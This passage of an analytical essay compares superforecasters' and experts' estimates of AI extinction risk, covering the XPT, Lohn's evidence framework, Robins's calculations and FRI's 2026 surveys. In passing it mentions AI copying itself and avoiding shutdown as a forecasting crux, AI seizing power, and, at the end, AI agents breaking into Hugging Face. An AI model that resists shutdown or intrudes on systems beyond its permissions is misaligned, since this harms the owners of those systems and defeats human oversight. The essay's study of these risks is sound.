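This preference is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's aliens example. They had just argued that skill on other questions is no evidence of skill on this one, but now they use skill on other questions to rank the two groups. The remark is conditional, so it doesn't flatly contradict the example, but they spend the rest of the essay arguing that the condition isn't met. They also say that even the superforecasters' figures "may be vast overestimates". A skeptic who quotes only the preference can present 0.38% as the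 number Narayanan and Kapoor endorse, when they want policymakers to use no such number.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have a rough scale in mind. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they said this was about a thousand times too high for the label. That puts their threshold for optimism near 0.015%, well below the superforecasters' median.

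### What governments should do without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of probability estimates partly because of how policymakers could use them. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths equals 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance equals 800,000. Either figure could justify drastic measures, and the choice between them rests on guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", and to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

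In a comment under the essay, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. He accepted policies that help when the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also help when it is high. Hickman asked how much restrictions would increase the risk, and what range of estimates the recommended policies were supposed to suit.

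These objections succeed against the claim that restrictions increase risk, which needs as much support as any p(doom). They are weaker against the appeal to legitimacy. Someone can hold that a state needs strong evidence before it limits freedom, so people should remain free when the evidence on both sides is weak. That is a view about the proper use of state power, which the XPT can't settle.

Hickman argues that people will make claims about the future anyway, and that probabilities are better than words like "negligible". In one exercise, 23 NATO officers gave widely varying meanings to phrases of this kind. She adds that some of the gravest risks lack a good reference class. The nuclear policy scholar James Acton compared forecasting nuclear use to predicting the 2024 US election using only results from before 1804, but he thought the attempt was worthwhile because it teaches us about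 the paths to escalation.

One of her examples unintentionally supports her argument. She imagines a person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a crippling AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Readers can catch the mistake only because she used numbers instead of writing "very unlikely" each time.

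Hickman also wants to judge people by their records on shorter-run AI questions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasting milestones is worthwhile, but complain that the milestones are often defined too weakly to matter. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed because the question only required good results on graduate exams. Such records can help identify who understands the pace of AI, but so far not who is right about extinction, since FRI found almost no correlation between forecasters' early accuracy in the XPT and their long-run views.

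### Asking about evidence and ignorance separately

Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from the same lack of evidence in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) and proposes asking for more numbers. He argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die with only three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for a star supports a confidence of only 1/6, which he calls Belief. Only two faces are certainly blank, so up to 4/6 could be stars, which he calls Plausibility. Someone asked for the probability might say 1/3, based on the three visible faces.

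Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into certainty of catastrophe $C$, certainty of no catastrophe $N$ and ignorance $I$, which add up to 1. Belief is $C$, Plausibility is $C + I$, and the ordinary probability is $C/(C+N)$. He cites the superforecasters' probability of 0.0038 and says their confidence in catastrophe was presumably much lower.

The eightfold gap between the XPT medians for superforecasters and AI experts does not necessarily mean that one side sees stronger evidence for extinction, because a single probability also reflects the evidence against it. A superforecaster with $C = 0.00038$, $N = 0.09962$ and $I = 0.9$ would report 0.38%. An AI expert with the same $C$ but an $N$ of only about 0.0123 would report 3%. They would agree exactly about the evidence for extinction and disagree about the evidence against it. The values of $C$, $N$ and $I$ are invented, and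 nobody asked the participants for their real ones.

The method has a serious weakness, which Lohn acknowledges. In one example, he combines two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. Their joint Belief is 0.32 if the rest of their confidence counts as ignorance, but 0.03 or 0.042, depending on the formula, if the rest counts as certainty that nothing will happen. An analyst who guesses what the experts meant can change the result tenfold. Asking the experts would avoid that guess, but their answers would still be attempts to "quantify the unknowable", in Lohn's words, and forecasters have had less practice with Belief than with probability.

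Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This would give Narayanan and Kapoor some of the explanation they want from forecasters. It might not lead to the policies they want, because Lohn expects that admitting so much ignorance could produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and push governments to do more.

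## Do the superforecasters' low numbers show that the fear is exaggerated?

If anyone is going to use such figures at all, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the superforecasters'. Other writers drop that condition. They argue that because superforecasters usually forecast better than subject experts and put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, the experts' alarm must be inflated.

Few named writers have set this argument out in full. The blog post *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023) states its first premise, "I trust superforecasters over domain experts", and cites their better track record. But the post doesn't dismiss the danger. It calls the superforecasters' figures for all causes "troublingly high" and ranks AI near the top of the list of threats.

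The blogger Liam Robins went further in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025). He broke the path to an AI disaster into steps and multiplied their probabilities, which gave a 30.63% chance of doom. He then multiplied by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't seem alarmed, and by 0.2 because superforecasters expected humanity to be fine. The result was 2.76%, but without the last adjustment it would have been nearly 14%. He called the superforecasters' opinion "the strongest argument against AI doom" that he knew of.

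Robins calls these multipliers Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, and it multiplies the claim's odds, not its probability. Applied to the odds, his three factors give a probability of 3.8%. His factor of 0.2 means that superforecasters would be five times as likely to report tiny numbers if humanity is safe as if it is doomed. Their track record would have to support that ratio. If they call almost any unprecedented disaster very unlikely, they would give the same low number in both cases, and the factor should be close to 1.

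Robins anticipates some of this when he asks why he should believe that anybody else can find a good answer if superforecasters can't. But if nobody can find one, he has no reason to divide his own estimate by five.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own fields. The two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

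However, individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Forecasters who habitually expect little change score well on such questions, whether or not they understand the subject.

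Superforecasters did not beat experts overall in the XPT, whatever their record in geopolitics, and they did worse than experts at forecasting AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition-style mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
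| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups had considered the Olympiad gold the least likely of the four results. The experts gave each result in the table two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. They aren't independent, because one advance in language models raises all the scores, so the evidence probably favors the experts by a factor much closer to three. This evidence is about how fast AI improves, and a forecaster who was badly wrong about the Olympiad could still be right that people would keep control of an AI capable of winning gold.

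Participants' short-run accuracy also did not correlate with any particular view of the long-run risks. Karger had expected this. He told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that the results would probably be "muddled", and compared the problem to looking at the start of a curve, where steady and exponential growth are hard to tell apart. The lack of correlation therefore removes one reason to prefer the low numbers without giving any reason to prefer the high ones.

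### What else the superforecasters said about AI

Anyone who trusts the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the risk that AI causes extinction by 2100 ought to take their other answers seriously too. They thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction as nuclear weapons, which they put at 0.074%. Hadshar rounds this up to "roughly an order of magnitude". But they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, at 4% against 2.13%. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe is crude, but it suggests they expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with under 2% of nuclear ones.

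The superforecasters also wanted to spend money on reducing AI risk. Before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and put AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even though they thought nuclear risk deserved more in total.

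These answers count against anyone who cites superforecasters as evidence that AI risk deserves no attention. But they don't show that 3% is a reasonable estimate, because a person can think that a 0.38% chance of extinction justifies a lot of research and still think the experts are exaggerating.

Another result seems to cast more doubt on the low numbers, because it suggests that they depended on the superforecasters doubting that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come soon. In the survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI, here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labor, had arrived by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered had earlier given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. With AGI assumed, their median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6% by 2100, and was 7% by 2200.

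The jump may come from the wording. The later question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about the probability of "human extinction", without specifying AI as the cause. Superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so they may have been answering a broader question. The usual reading, that AGI by 2070 would bring a 1% risk of extinction from AI by 2100, also fits badly with their other forecasts. Combined with an overall risk of 0.225%, it would mean that AGI had at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070, yet the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060. Medians from different questions needn't fit together exactly, and the definitions of advanced AI differed, but the fourfold increase is weak evidence about what superforecasters would think if AI arrived early.

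### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried participants

Robins took his superforecaster figure of 0.12% from FRI's follow-up study, not from the XPT. FRI chose that study's participants because they disagreed (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*). The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts. FRI found them through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder.

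For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. FRI asked them to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The skeptics had little to do with that drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the new attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

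Jeroen Willems, commenting under Robins's essay, pointed out that a group recruited for its skepticism can't show what superforecasters in general believe. But the study provides a better argument for the low numbers than any track record does. The case for AI doom is a long chain of informal reasoning, and if careful people spend 80 hours on it and remain unpersuaded, the reasoning may be weak. The XPT's superforecasters, whom FRI hadn't chosen for their skepticism, barely changed their forecasts either. However, the concerned participants also heard the other side at length and still gave 20%, so by the same standard the skeptics' arguments may be weak too.

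FRI also asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. According to Karger, the skeptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance but would raise their estimate of the risk roughly tenfold if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the skeptics as unmoved by theoretical arguments but willing to respond to demonstrations.

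The two groups hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI was coming. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. This limits how much the superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks can explain. If $A$ is the arrival of powerful AI by 2100 and $E$ is an existential catastrophe that requires it, then

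$$P(E) = P(A)\,P(E \mid A).$$

Raising $P(A)$ from 90% to certainty would raise the skeptics' estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%. An earlier arrival would leave more years for something to go wrong before 2100, so the full correction should be larger. But the skeptics' estimate would have to rise more than a hundredfold to reach the concerned group's. Nearly all the disagreement was about what would happen once powerful AI existed, and no mathematics test measures that.

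Much of the disagreement was also about timing. The skeptics' median year for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or push average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* lists the skeptics' 30% alongside the XPT medians without separating the two studies, so readers could attribute the figure to the XPT's superforecasters.

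The 30% doesn't contradict the 0.12%, because it covers far more outcomes and many more years. A 30% risk spread evenly over a thousand years would still come to about 2.7% by 2100, so the skeptics must have expected most of the bad outcomes to come later or to fall short of extinction. Some of them disliked being treated as unworried. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another objected to reserving the word "concerned" for the other camp.

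The forecaster Peter Wildeford, who took part in the study, complained in a comment on Robins's essay that people "routinely" misinterpret the study. He said that FRI had asked about literal extinction, and that many skeptics expected AI to matter enormously without killing everyone. His own estimate was 20% to 30% for doom but under 5% for extinction. Willems replied by quoting the study's definition of existential catastrophe, which also included an unrecoverable collapse. Wildeford had misremembered the question, but most of his complaint still holds. Lukas Finnveden added in the same discussion that an AI could seize all power and still keep more than a million people alive. Many people would call that doom, but it would not have counted as an existential catastrophe in the study.

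### Whom to believe

Peter McCluskey, who took part in the XPT as a superforecaster, published an account that supporters of the higher numbers often cite. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had one clear success, with someone who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey pointed that person to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical methods for reasoning about cause and effect.

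*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites McCluskey's account to support the view that people with very low estimates don't understand the AI alignment problem, though its author admits that this assumption may be biased. But McCluskey saw little sign that either group knew much he didn't already know, and he thought that many of the changes of mind might be "the blind leading the blind".

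The same post quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who noticed that each group had learned of the other's estimates and kept its own. He joked that this was "an endorsement of non-updating" and asked, "who am I to disagree with such luminaries?" But both groups could have been unreasonable to keep their estimates. His reasoning also doesn't help a reader who doesn't yet have an estimate to keep.

Besides citing the selection of worried experts, those who side with the superforecasters point out that knowing how to build a language model doesn't make someone an expert on wars, governments or the logistics of killing eight billion people. Superforecasters have practice with at least the political questions. Their critics reply that AI lacks the precedents that geopolitics offers, so a generalist who knows little about the technology may base a forecast on the fact that no past invention has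 wiped out humanity.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters deserve more trust if the future resembles the normal times in which they built their track records, and that experts on the frontier deserve more if AI is changing the world too fast for that. This is sensible, but it makes the choice circular, because readers have to decide how disruptive AI will be before they know whose forecasts about it to trust.

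Robins has since changed his mind about how far to defer. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026), he writes that AI has made breakthroughs across mathematics since mid-2025, and he cites the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold as a reason to suspect that they underestimate the danger as well. He now averages their estimate with his own, giving theirs a weight of 60%:

$$0.6 \times 0.88\% + 0.4 \times 42.22\% = 17.42\%.$$

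Most of the increase comes from this new method. His own step-by-step estimate rose only from 37.5%, in a later version of the 2025 essay, to 42.22%. He admits that the weight is largely arbitrary. It also greatly affects the answer, which would be about 9% with a weight of 80%.

### Newer estimates

The 0.88% in Robins's formula is the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 in a survey that FRI ran in May and June 2026. He also gives their figures for 2030 (0.1%) and 2100 (2.4%). For an event of the same size, the XPT's superforecasters had given 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. Wildeford had guessed in 2025 that the skeptics' estimates would rise if someone asked them again. The 2030 figure is ten times higher, but the 2100 figure has hardly changed, even though it comes from a different panel after almost four years of rapid progress. FRI didn't ask about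 extinction in this survey, so there is no matching update to the 0.38%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The superforecasters gave a higher probability than the experts, 70% against 62%, to a much smaller disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

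Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median forecast for the year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's likely impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

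If superforecasters had given low numbers in 2022 mainly because they thought AI was hype, their estimate for 2100 should have risen as they gave up that belief, but it has barely moved. Either their estimate never depended much on expecting slow progress, or they haven't yet worked through what faster progress implies. FRI finished collecting these forecasts a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The break-in was closer to the kind of demonstration that skeptics said in 2023 would change their views than anything they had seen by then.
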